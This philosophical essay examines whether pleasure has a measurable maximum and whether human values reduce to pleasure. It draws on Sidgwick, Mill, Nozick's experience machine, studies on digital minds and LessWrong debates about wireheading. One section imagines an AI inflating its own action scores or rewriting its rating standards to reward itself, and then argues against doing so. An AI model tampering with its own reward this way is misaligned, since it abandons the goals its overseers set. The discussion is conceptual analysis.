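A ranking of pleasures is enough to choose one evening out, but to choose a week of them you also need to know how much more you enjoy one than another. Suppose you enjoy parties more than concerts, and concerts more than baths. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 10, 2 and 1. Compare two concerts with a party followed by a bath. With the first set of scores, they tie at 4 each. With the second, the party and the bath win by 11 to 4.

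One way to measure the gaps is with gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) do this for the value of whole futures in *No Easy Eutopia*. They count a superb future as more than twice as good as a merely pleasant one if a 50% chance of the superb future, with human extinction otherwise, is better than the pleasant one for certain. You could do the same for evenings. If the party scores 10 and a dull evening at home scores 0, a concert scores 6 if going to it for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the party and a 40% chance of the dull evening.

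But a person's choices between gambles can reflect their attitude to risk as well as their pleasure. Someone who hates uncertainty might give up the concert only for an 80% chance of the party. The concert would then score 8, though it felt no better. The method measures how much people prefer things, and treating the result as an amount of pleasure requires a further assumption.

If some pleasures can't be ranked against each other, the goal of maximising pleasure can still guide some choices, but not all. Suppose you can't compare an evening of dancing with an evening of meditation, but you know that dancing to a good band is more fun than dancing to a bad one. Then no evening is the most pleasant, but you still have a reason to avoid the bad band.

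### Excitement and calm

Even with a perfect scale for each component, we need a rule for combining them. Suppose enjoyment consists only of excitement and calm, each measured from 0 to 1. If a brain can have both at 1 together, we don't have to decide how much calm a given amount of excitement is worth, because no other state has more of either and so that state is best under any sensible rule.

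Now suppose excitement and calm can't add up to more than 1.2, so a brain at full excitement can have at most 0.2 of calm. The table shows how four rules score three possible states, with excitement given first.

| Rule | (1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × excitement + 0.4 × calm | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 × excitement + 0.6 × calm | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 × excitement + 0.5 × calm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
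| excitement × calm | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The best state is a frenzy under the first rule, a trance under the second and an even mixture under the last. With equal weights, all states that use the full 1.2 tie for best. Changing the weight on excitement from 0.49 to 0.51 would therefore move the best state from one extreme to the other.

So even a short list of components needs weights unless a brain can reach the maximum of every component at once, in which case a long list wouldn't need them either.

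The choice of units can also hide an assumption about how much each part counts. Setting both ceilings at 1 treats full excitement and full calm as equally pleasant. If full excitement is three times as pleasant, its scale should run from 0 to 3, and adding the two scores would favour excitement. Multiplying avoids this problem, since tripling every excitement score triples every product and leaves the order unchanged. But it also gives full excitement with no calm a score of zero, the same as feeling nothing, which is hard to believe of someone enjoying a roller coaster.

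The rule also affects how far ordinary life falls short of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. If enjoyment had five components like these, averaging them would put a typical moment at half the pleasure it could have, while multiplying them would put it at about 3%, so someone who multiplies has a much stronger reason to want a wire.

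If all enjoyments share a single feeling, there is a fact about which mixture contains the most of it, and the right rule for weighting them describes that fact. If there are several separate ways of feeling good, there may be no such fact, and someone has to choose the weights. Their choice might depend on their mood. An excited person might give more weight to excitement and a calm person more to calm, in which case each would think they were already close to the maximum. An engineer who asked the same person for instructions in both moods could get opposite answers.

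### Can anyone add up pleasures?

Most hedonists add up the pleasure of separate moments. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, the philosopher Green objected that "the greatest possible sum of pleasures" has no meaning. According to a summary by his editor, A. C. Bradley, Green argued that a sum of pleasures isn't itself a pleasure. People can think about the sum but can't feel it or imagine feeling it, so having one pleasure after another brings them no nearer to it. Green concluded that people who say they want the greatest sum of pleasures actually want lasting satisfaction for a self that outlives each pleasure.

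Sidgwick replied that hours don't exist together either, since each is over before the next begins, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody can add them up. Green had at first denied that pleasant feelings could be added. By the time of the *Prolegomena* he admitted that people could add them in thought, and denied only that anyone could enjoy the total. In Sidgwick's view this gave hedonists everything they needed, because no hedonist had expected to enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once.

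Sidgwick also rejected the idea that an aim has to be a state you can reach. Someone who wants to read as many good novels as possible will never hold them all in mind at once and will never finish, but they can still tell that a week with a good novel serves their aim better than a week without one. Similarly, you can aim to increase your future balance of pleasure over pain as long as your actions can affect it.

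Green also argued against people who think that everyone always acts on their strongest desire, and that this is always a desire for what seems most pleasant. If they are right, Green argued, people already get as much pleasure as their actions can produce, so there is no point in telling them to get more. But people who always choose what seems most pleasant can still miss some pleasure, for example by skipping a film because they underestimate how much they would enjoy it a second time. Most hedonists can also avoid the argument by denying that pleasure is everyone's only motive.

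Sidgwick was right that the sum has a meaning, but he didn't show that adding is the right way to combine moments. Suppose one life has yearly pleasures of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another has 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but someone can prefer the life that gets better without making an arithmetic mistake. Or suppose one life has a year at 10 followed by three years at 1, and another has four years at 5. The steady life has the higher total, 20 against 13, but the other has the best single year.

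Most of these disagreements would disappear for a brain that could stay at its ceiling. Four years at 10 have the highest possible total, average, worst year and best year. The disagreements return if a brain can't stay there, perhaps because ecstasy today causes exhaustion tomorrow. Someone then has to decide how much of tomorrow's pleasure to give up for today's, just as they had to decide how much calm to give up for excitement.

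### Does pleasure have a maximum?

The worry that pleasure has no maximum goes back to Plato. In the *Philebus*, Socrates puts hotter and colder in a class of unlimited things, because anything that varies by degree has no limit of its own. Philebus puts pleasure in the same class, saying it wouldn't be perfectly good if it weren't unlimited in quantity and degree. Socrates answers that pain would then be unlimited too, so being unlimited can't be what makes pleasure good.

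Pleasure can come in degrees and still have a maximum, just as a glass can be more or less full and at some point is completely full. A brain with finitely many states has a most pleasant one. With infinitely many states, there could be a ceiling but no best state, if pleasure could reach 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but never 1. This hardly matters in practice, because you could get so close to 1 that nobody would notice the difference.

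"Maximise pleasure" could make sense even if pleasure has no upper limit. "Earn as much as you can" is a clear instruction, although there is no largest possible amount of money, because each person has a limited number of jobs to choose from. An endless list of options can leave you with no best choice. Suppose a machine will give you any whole number of blissful days that you type in. You could always have typed a larger number, so no choice is the best. You still know that ten days are better than nine, and that stopping at some number is better than typing forever.

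Lives that never end are harder to compare. One unit of pleasure a day forever and two units a day forever both add up to infinity, so their totals don't show that the second life is better. Comparing the lives day by day does show this, but it doesn't settle which is better if one life has more pleasure on odd days and the other has more on even days.

Socrates' next point is a bigger problem for muflax. He says that music comes from giving definite proportions to high and low, and fast and slow, which have no limits of their own. If enjoyment works like this, pushing every component to its ceiling would give the wrong mixture, as it might on Labukt's view. You could still maximise how good the whole experience is, just as a cook can aim for the best soup without adding as much salt as possible.

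### Higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill thought that the quality of a pleasure matters as well as the quantity. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he gives a test for whether one pleasure is of higher quality than another. People who know both well must prefer the higher one even when it brings more discontent, and must refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other that they are capable of enjoying.

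The standard objection to higher pleasures is that their quality must be either just a greater quantity of pleasure or something valuable besides pleasure, which a hedonist can't accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the objection's assumption that quality can't be a feature of the pleasure itself. Either way, a goal that includes higher pleasures can be coherent.

Suppose poetry is a higher pleasure than warm baths. In the strictest version of Mill's idea, you compare two options by their hours of poetry and consider baths only if those hours are equal. Two hours of poetry and no baths are then better than one hour of poetry and a million baths. You can easily maximise pleasure under this rule. If you are awake for 16 hours and can enjoy poetry for only 3 of them, the best day has 3 hours of poetry and up to 13 in the bath.

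But you may not be able to give every option a single number. Suppose a day can contain any amount of poetry from 0 to 1 hour, plus either one bath or none. You always prefer the day with more poetry, and a bath only breaks ties. For each amount of poetry, the day with a bath must score higher than the day without one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different amounts of poetry can't overlap, because more poetry always scores higher. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each amount of poetry would need its own fraction. But there are more points on a line than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for every amount of poetry, and you can't represent this ranking by giving each day a single ordinary number.

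Mill may not have this problem, because he mentions only the quantities of pleasure that human nature is capable of. Suppose people can notice only whole steps of pleasure, and nobody can enjoy more than 99 steps of baths. You could then score a day as 100 × (steps of poetry) + (steps of baths). One more step of poetry would outweigh all the baths a person could ever enjoy, and both pleasures would fit on one scale.

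A strict ranking isn't contradictory, but it leads to strange choices when outcomes are uncertain. To put values on a numerical scale using gambles, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume continuity. This means that if poetry is better than a bath and a bath is better than nothing, some chance of poetry is exactly as good as a certain bath. In the strict ranking, even a one-in-a-billion chance of poetry is better than a certain bath, so no chance of poetry is exactly as good as the bath. Someone who followed the ranking would refuse a bath whenever running the water made them slightly less likely to finish a poem.

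### Getting pleasure by not trying

The paradox of hedonism is the claim that people who aim at pleasure get less of it. Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that people are happy only if their minds are on something other than their own happiness, and that they stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are.

The paradox of hedonism, that aiming directly at pleasure can reduce it, is a problem with the method rather than the goal. People who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake, but falling asleep is still a coherent goal. Suppose an evening with friends gives you 8 units of pleasure if you are absorbed in the conversation, and 5 if you keep checking how much you are enjoying it. Wanting the most pleasure is then a good reason to stop checking. Sidgwick likewise concluded that a sensible hedonist should partly put the goal out of sight and not aim at it directly.

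He was similarly relaxed about the objection that the calculations would never end. A general ordering a march and a doctor recommending a change of air can't consider everything that might happen. They concentrate on the most important possibilities, and a hedonist can do the same.

The paradox may even support muflax's plan. You enjoy a conversation less when you watch yourself having it, but a wire might work whatever you were thinking about. If so, someone who kept spoiling ordinary pleasures by pursuing them would gain more from a wire than someone who easily became absorbed in them.

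### Whose pleasure?

Each brain has its own ceiling on pleasure, so one way to have more pleasure is to get a different brain. If an engineer raised your ceiling from 10 to 100 by replacing most of your brain, would that maximise your pleasure, or would it replace you with someone happier? Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the ethics of conscious machines, warn that radical changes to people's minds might destroy their personal identity. muflax was mostly interested in muflax's own pleasure, and so would need an answer before deciding how much of the brain to rebuild.

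Copying raises a similar problem. Suppose someone could run your mind as software and make a second copy, with both copies at the ceiling. Your pleasure may have doubled if both are you, but it hasn't changed if the second copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear which is right for an exact copy. The instruction to maximise *your* pleasure would then have no clear meaning, even though every feeling could be measured exactly.

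To maximise everyone's pleasure, you have to compare different minds, though you don't have to decide who is who. The gambling method doesn't allow such comparisons. Suppose a treat would raise either Ann's score from 4 to 6 or Bob's from 3 to 8. Bob's gain looks larger, at 5 points to Ann's 2, but you could multiply all of Ann's scores by 10 without changing any choice she makes, and her gain would then be 20.

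Some methods put people on a common scale by giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom object that this could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. If pleasure is something felt, there may be a fact about whether Ann or Bob feels more of it, but nobody has a reliable way to find out.

### What is left to maximise at the ceiling?

Someone who has reached their pleasure ceiling and can't raise it can only increase their total pleasure by staying there longer. Even a wireheaded person would then have a reason to care about the outside world, because the wire needs power and the body needs food. They might also have a reason to stay a little below the ceiling. Someone who gets 10 units of pleasure a day, but is too blissful to look after themselves and dies after a year, gets 3,650 units in total, while someone who stays at 9 and lives for another 50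 years gets more than 164,000.

For a mind running on a computer, how long pleasure lasts might also depend on how fast the mind runs. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. They argue that such a life should be measured by how long it seems to the mind living it. At a thousand times human speed, a mind with the same ceiling on pleasure as yours could have a thousand subjective years of bliss in one calendar year.

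Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people's pleasures may be weaker than they could be. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineered minds could perhaps have pleasures as intense as our worst agonies, or more intense. They present this argument as speculative.

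A ceiling on the intensity of pleasure might not limit the amount of pleasure in a mind. The ceiling might be a feeling that takes up all of someone's attention and overrides every other concern. Shulman and Bostrom say that a larger, "more conscious" mind could plausibly contain more pleasure of the same intensity. Similarly, a large room holds more heat than a small one at the same temperature. It isn't obvious that minds have a size in this sense. If they do, making pleasure as intense as possible is a different goal from creating as much of it as possible.

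The simplest way to get more pleasure is to have more minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* says that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse this with a single mind having a greater capacity. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being, but the first route they discuss is creating a vast number of digital minds, which could happen because software is easy to copy. The objection is fair as far as the definition goes, since each of a million copies of an ordinary mind is no better at turning resources into well-being than the original. But for someone who only wants the largest total, it makes no difference whether the extra pleasure is in one mind or a million.

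When minds can be added, maximising total pleasure can even mean keeping each mind below its ceiling. Suppose a computer has 100 units of power. A mind at its ceiling, a pleasure level of 10, uses 10 units, while a mind at level 9 uses only 5. The computer can run ten minds at the ceiling, for a total pleasure of 100, or twenty at level 9, for a total of 180.

| Rule | Ten minds at 10 | Twenty minds at 9 |
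|---|---|---|
| Total pleasure | 100 | 180 |
| Average pleasure | 10 | 9 |
| Total pleasure above 8.5 per mind | 15 | 10 |

The last rule is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only to the extent that it is better than some positive level. The total is largest when every mind is left short of its ceiling, so muflax's advice to push every component to the top would be wrong for someone who wants to maximise the world's total pleasure. As with excitement and calm, people who agree about all the facts can disagree about what the maximum is.

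### A limit per mind or a limit on value

If every mind has a ceiling but there can always be more minds, total pleasure has no ceiling. Some people think there is a limit to how *valuable* all that pleasure could be, which is a different kind of bound. Suppose each mind can feel at most 10 units, and the value of H units in total is:

value = H / (H + 1,000)

A hundred minds at the ceiling have 1,000 units of pleasure and a value of 0.5. With 900 minds the value is 0.9, and with 9,900 it is 0.99. Total pleasure keeps growing in proportion to the number of minds, but the value never reaches 1. Either bound could hold without the other. For example, one mind's pleasure might have no ceiling, while the value of that pleasure still levelled off.

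On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources used to produce it. Some arrangement of matter then produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They estimate that people or their descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

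This makes a linear view very demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed future of 100 billion wonderfully happy people in our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view the gamble is vastly better, because 0.001% of 20 billion galaxies is 200,000 galaxies. Many people find this conclusion fanatical, which is one reason to think value has an upper limit.

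But an upper limit might not change much. If it applies to the whole universe, and there are already a vast number of happy beings elsewhere, anything we add will be tiny in comparison. In the formula above, if H is already 1 trillion, the second mind we add is worth almost as much as the first, so we would make nearly the same choices as someone who thought value had no limit. To be satisfied with a modest number of happy minds, you would need a low limit on the value of what *we* add, ignoring everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems.

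Even with a low limit, which option is better can depend on how pain enters the calculation. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare producing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with producing 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose x units of good have a value of x / (x + 1), and x units of bad are bad by the same amount. If you subtract the bad first and then apply the formula, the first option is worth 9/10, or 0.90, and the second 5/6, or about 0.83. If you apply the formula to good and bad separately and then subtract, the first option is worth about 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, while the second is still worth about 0.83.

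Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to calculate good and bad separately, which makes small amounts of suffering extremely important. If one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on good, and bad counts in the same way, then one solar system of suffering gets more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation could then fill every star system it could reach with minds at their ceilings, except for one full of suffering, and still lose more than half of its potential value.

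## If fun is simple, are human values simple?

A person whose enjoyment had only one component could still want to know the truth, or to see their children do well, for its own sake. So even if muflax was right about what fun is made of, human values are simple only if premise 3 is also true, and what matters to people is their enjoyment, not its causes.

Many LessWrong writers think people value a lot of different things for their own sake, and that no short rule captures them all. They call this the complexity of value. The entry *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a site that explains ideas about AI, illustrates it with a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure.

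Two goals that go together in everyday life can stop doing so when someone finds a much better way to pursue one of them. People who want to be happy usually want to be free too, so happiness can seem to explain the rest of the list. Arbital gives a counterexample, in which something very powerful cares only about happiness. It wouldn't protect anyone's freedom, because it could get more happiness from a large number of brains set to the maximum.

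### The discovery pill

The futurist Greg Stock once argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky describes replying that such pills were probably possible, but he wouldn't take one. Stock said the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

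Yudkowsky argues that people can have reasons other than happiness for doing things, even if those things usually make them happy. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post, he may take ibuprofen both because he values feeling less pain for its own sake and because he wants to finish the post. To show that all value reduces to happiness, you would have to show that happiness is the *only* consequence people value, not just one that is always present. He credits this point to Sober and Wilson.

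Ordinary choices rarely show which of their results a person wanted. Suppose you visit a friend a hundred times, and each visit makes both of you happier. Someone watching couldn't tell whether you went for your own pleasure, your friend's, or both. The pill is useful because it offers the joy of a discovery without the discovery.

Yudkowsky doesn't think discoveries or works of art have value without anyone to enjoy them. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it. Suppose the joy alone is worth 4, an unenjoyed discovery nothing, and the two together 10. A pill that gave you only the joy could then be worth taking if you had nothing better to do, but it would be a poor substitute for science unless it gave you far more joy.

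One commenter doubted that the pill would work, because your mind would search for an achievement and find nothing. If so, the pill would also have to give you a false memory of a discovery, which many people would object to more strongly.

Another commenter argued that happiness must be everyone's final reason, because we use the word for whatever we ultimately value. That makes the claim true by definition, but it doesn't help muflax. If "happiness" includes whatever Yudkowsky ultimately wants, it includes making real discoveries, which the pill doesn't provide.

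### Why only your own experience?

MixedNuts compared valuing only your own experience to valuing only green things. Another example in *Natural wireheadings* was Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Clippy has to estimate how many paperclips exist, but doesn't want its estimate to be too high. If it could either make ten paperclips or make itself believe there were a thousand, it would make the ten.

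MixedNuts also argued that one brain is too small to contain everything that matters. Other people's joys, achievements and wisdom on a single day add up to more than MixedNuts could hold even at the height of bliss, and MixedNuts thought it would be odd if all of that were worthless.

This is a good argument against assuming that people can only care about themselves. But a hedonist can accept that other people's pleasure matters and still deny that anything except pleasure does. A hedonist can also say that experience isn't an arbitrary category like green things, because a universe without experience would contain nobody for whom things could go well or badly. Yudkowsky's view of the unseen screensaver is close to this. But experience could be necessary for value without being the only thing that matters.

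### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were making a friend or writing a great novel. In his 1989 version, you go in for the rest of your life and forget that you did. Friendly aliens run the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

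Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. If reality is valuable, that might explain why so many people care about it, though their caring doesn't prove that it is valuable. Premise 3 is more vulnerable to this argument than hedonism is, because it is about what matters *to the person*. If people care about reality, premise 3 is false of them even if they are mistaken to care.

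Most people refuse Nozick's offer. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 84% of 79 students preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the conditions of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers make such mistakes about as often as other people.

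People may also refuse because they prefer to leave things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students to imagine they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had only 24 participants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the prison result, which makes people look much less attached to reality than the Monaco result does.

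In another version, De Brigard warned people that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. This suggests that people's starting point matters a lot, but Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's scenarios just give the advantage of familiarity to the machine. If familiarity helps both sides equally, the unbiased share choosing reality should be about halfway between the 84% who chose it from outside and the 41% who chose it from inside, or around 62%. This is only a rough guide because the two groups answered quite different questions.

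Weijers tried to remove the biases one at a time. About 16% of people chose the machine in Nozick's version. When he changed the wording to reduce irrelevant worries, about 32% did. When people chose for a stranger instead of themselves, about 44% chose the machine. In the last version, the stranger, Boris, had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar. Boris had been much happier in the machine, and about 55% of people said he should choose it.

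Rowland argues that someone can choose the machine for Boris and still value reality. Suppose a life's score is its units of pleasure, plus 3 if the life is real. If the machine offers 10 units and reality offers 6, the machine scores higher, 10 to 9. If both offer 6, reality scores higher, 9 to 6.

To test this, Rowland stipulated that Boris would be equally happy in either life and asked 81 people what he should do. Of these, 73 chose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant. The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But when asked to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most people in the study therefore seem to value reality at least enough to break a tie. Along with Weijers's result, this suggests that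 many people would give up reality for enough extra pleasure.

### Other people and real things

Some people who refuse the machine may be more attached to their friends than to reality. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 online workers about a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life but no contact with real people, and 42% said they should accept. In the version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Participants would never meet them again, but the machine would simulate improved versions of them. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

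*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes a thought experiment in which every other human is removed from the world, and you can stay in your familiar surroundings or enter a machine that continues your relationships. Weijers expects you to choose the machine. That seems plausible, since the machine offers the experience of friendship, while reality offers neither the experience nor the friends. Many people's attachment to reality therefore seems to depend on who is in it. But someone could choose the machine while thinking it much better to have real friends.

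In the 2018 study, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine if their families weren't in machines, but not if their families were. This is faintly relevant to muflax, because MixedNuts suspected that depression was behind muflax's view. But Weijers tested many personal characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

Economists have studied a similar question. In *Red or Blue Pill?* (design registered as Arrieta and Bolte, 2023), participants make decisions for another participant, Alex, who prefers one of two objects. What Alex gets can change while what he believes stays the same. In another experiment where people chose for others, reported in Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, 42% treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So about 71% thought that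 what actually happens matters even if the person doesn't know about it. The 22% are close to muflax's view, though beliefs are not the same as pleasures, which suggests that a minority of people share something like that view.

In all these studies, people choose between deception and reality, but muflax's wire needn't deceive anyone, because you could know exactly where the pleasure came from. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something closer to this when they replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. The share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Some people who refuse a false life may not object to a wire, though others, like MixedNuts, think a feeling of triumph should come from an actual triumph.

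### What hedonists say now

De Brigard still thinks biases explain much of the reluctance to use the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk, and points to users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But people in Second Life talk to real people, so their friendships are good evidence that a place needn't be physical to matter, but weaker evidence that people would be content with friends who didn't exist.

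Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. For example, a child might come to care about honesty because people praised her for telling the truth. But pleasure can help create a desire without being what the desire is for. You might become fond of someone because you enjoyed their company, and then want them to be happy after you die.

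Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have a better reply. Roger Crisp, who also defends hedonism, compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while the other is spent in a machine. Most people think the real life is better. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people are judging how morally good the lives are, because only the real one helps anybody else. The two lives could still be equally good for the person living them.

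That would protect the claim that well-being consists only of pleasure, but not premise 3. If you refuse bliss because you want to help other people, something besides your enjoyment matters to you. Some people who refused Nozick's machine said they had responsibilities to others, and philosophers mentioned husbands, children and girlfriends. Researchers studying well-being have good reason to exclude these answers, but the answers are direct evidence against the claim that people care only about how their own lives feel.

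### Debunking values by their origins

muflax had a different explanation for people's opposition to hedonistic optimisation. Evolution might favour people who *claim* to oppose it, because they look willing to make sacrifices for others. Or the attitude might spread from person to person because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits anyone who has it. muflax didn't think this discredited such values, since people are free to value what they like, but thought it might explain why some people had them and others didn't.

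To debunk a value, you would need to argue that people would hold it whether or not the thing was worth valuing, so their holding it isn't evidence of its worth. A compass that always points towards a magnet in your pocket might happen to point north, but you can't use it to find out which way north is. Similarly, if people refuse to be wireheaded because refusal once won them allies, their refusal might not be evidence that wireheading is bad.

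MixedNuts applied the same argument to pleasure by asking where muflax's own reasons came from. Animals that weren't drawn to pleasant things would have left fewer descendants, so we would value pleasure whether or not it was worth having. The best reason muflax could give for thinking pleasure good was that it felt that way.

A hedonist could reply that evolution explains which things please us, but that we know pleasure is good just by feeling it. Someone who bites into a ripe peach doesn't have to infer that the experience is pleasant. But knowing that it feels good is different from knowing that it is worth pursuing above everything else, and evolution could have given us a strong conviction about that too. Even if the reply works, it shows only that pleasure is good, not that friendship or knowledge isn't.

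The claim that people are just trying to look good is easier to test, because it implies they should care less when nobody is watching. Weijers's students answered anonymously in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 84% still preferred reality. This doesn't rule out muflax's explanation, because the students might have been trying to impress themselves or following a habit they had learned in public.

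muflax's reason for keeping only pleasure was simplicity. A simple theory is often a good choice when two theories explain the same facts. It's less clear why you should want fewer things just because a shorter list is tidier. MixedNuts refused to give up variety merely to make a system of values more elegant.

### Is boredom a value or a fault?

Boredom is a good test of premise 3 because it can be both an unpleasant feeling and a sign that people want something besides pleasure. muflax called it a "bad feature", but Yudkowsky says in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that if he had to name the three most important human qualities, they would be sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

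He thinks some repetition shouldn't be boring. We don't want to get bored with breathing, which we need for everything else we do, or with learning from evidence, which can lead to endlessly different discoveries. We should get bored with activities that are neither so necessary nor so varied, such as playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever, even if the colour of a few pixels changed each time. People want a steady supply of things that can teach them something new.

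Yudkowsky suggests that boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but that we now value novelty for its own sake. He compares this to enjoying sex while using birth control. An agent that wanted only paperclips would explore while it expected to find better ways of making them, then repeat the best method.

Suppose your favourite game gives you 10 units of pleasure a day. A day spent trying other games gives you 4, with a 1% chance of finding one that will give you 12 a day from then on. By searching, you lose 6 units today for an expected gain of 1% of 2 units for each day you have left. If you care only about pleasure, searching makes sense only if you have more than 300 days left. Someone who values novelty for its own sake might try a new game even on the last day of their life.

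muflax could cure boredom by removing the feeling, but a person who values novelty might refuse the cure. Imagine a pill that would let you enjoy one level of a game for a thousand years without getting tired of it. If boredom is just a nuisance, the pill is wonderful. If you think a life spent on one level would be missing something, the pill might be worse than boredom, because you would no longer notice what was missing.

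The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom* whether the essay described the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said quite a few people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they get money, sex and status. They may want a new car every year because it impresses people, not because they expect to learn anything from it. Someone replied that even these people's lives probably change enough to teach them something, and that they would hate a life as repetitive as one level of a game.

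Both could be right, because people can tolerate some repetition and still want other things. But Hanson's doubt is a serious problem if Yudkowsky is describing what everyone values. Another commenter pointed out that some people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times while others need the latest *Final Fantasy*. Yudkowsky also admits that human boredom probably doesn't work exactly as he describes. He is partly saying how it *should* work, and people who like different games may not share that ideal.

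muflax had doubts too. Later in the thread, muflax wondered what a person would do after satisfying all their values, and gave the wirehead's answer, which was to change yourself so that you never get bored and enjoy the ride. muflax then added that they were no longer so sure about it.

### The part that chooses and the part that rates

muflax's retraction began with a simple picture of how minds make decisions. A mind compares the rewards it expects from different actions and picks the action with the highest reward. The rewards determine the choice, so muflax had concluded that only the rewards matter, and that it would make sense to produce them directly.

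To examine this, muflax imagined an AI reading its own program. One part receives a list of actions with a score for each and returns the action with the highest score. Suppose the list says:

- help a friend: 7
- watch a film: 5

The AI could add a third action, "do nothing", and give it a score of a million. The part that chooses actions would then pick it every time, and would meet its goal if that goal is only to get a high score.

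But muflax realised that the choosing part isn't the whole mind. Another part had given helping a friend a 7 and the film a 5 by its own standards, and the false entry bypasses those standards without meeting them. The AI could also change the rating part so that it gave every action a million, but muflax saw that this would again favour the choosing part. The rating part cares about whatever its standards refer to, and rewriting them would defeat its purpose.

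The change looks attractive only if you make the mistake of judging it by the scores that will exist afterwards. If the rating part gives high scores to helping friends and scores the change before the AI makes it, it will predict that a mind with the false entry will never help a friend again, and might give the change a 0. The choosing part will then pick "help a friend", which scores 7.

This removes one argument for wireheading, but it doesn't refute hedonism. If the rating part scores actions only by how much pleasure they will produce, it might score the wire very highly, and wireheading would then satisfy the whole mind. So the case for wireheading depends on the rating part's standards. muflax saw that these would be hard to determine, because what people do often matches neither what they say they want nor what they think they want.

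muflax still found it hard to see how neurons could care about anything outside the brain, since they respond only to the signals that trigger them. But a map of Paris is only ink on paper, and it is still about Paris. A desire might likewise consist of brain activity and be about a friend. Unable to settle the matter, muflax withdrew support for wireheading until they understood it better, and also promised to try not to blow up any worlds.

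### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes on LessWrong, argued in 2010 that even if humans have many separate values, a future shaped by those values might not be as varied as they are. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium that was much stronger than all the others. The alien would live much like a human until it had enough power to fulfil that desire, and then most of the universe would look the same.

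Something similar could happen to people without the extra desire, because some values may be much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose one planet each would fully satisfy your desires for friendship, art and freedom, but you always want more pleasure. With four planets, you would use only one for pleasure, but with a million you would use 999,997. You would still have four values, none reducible to the others, but a visitor could easily think you had only one.

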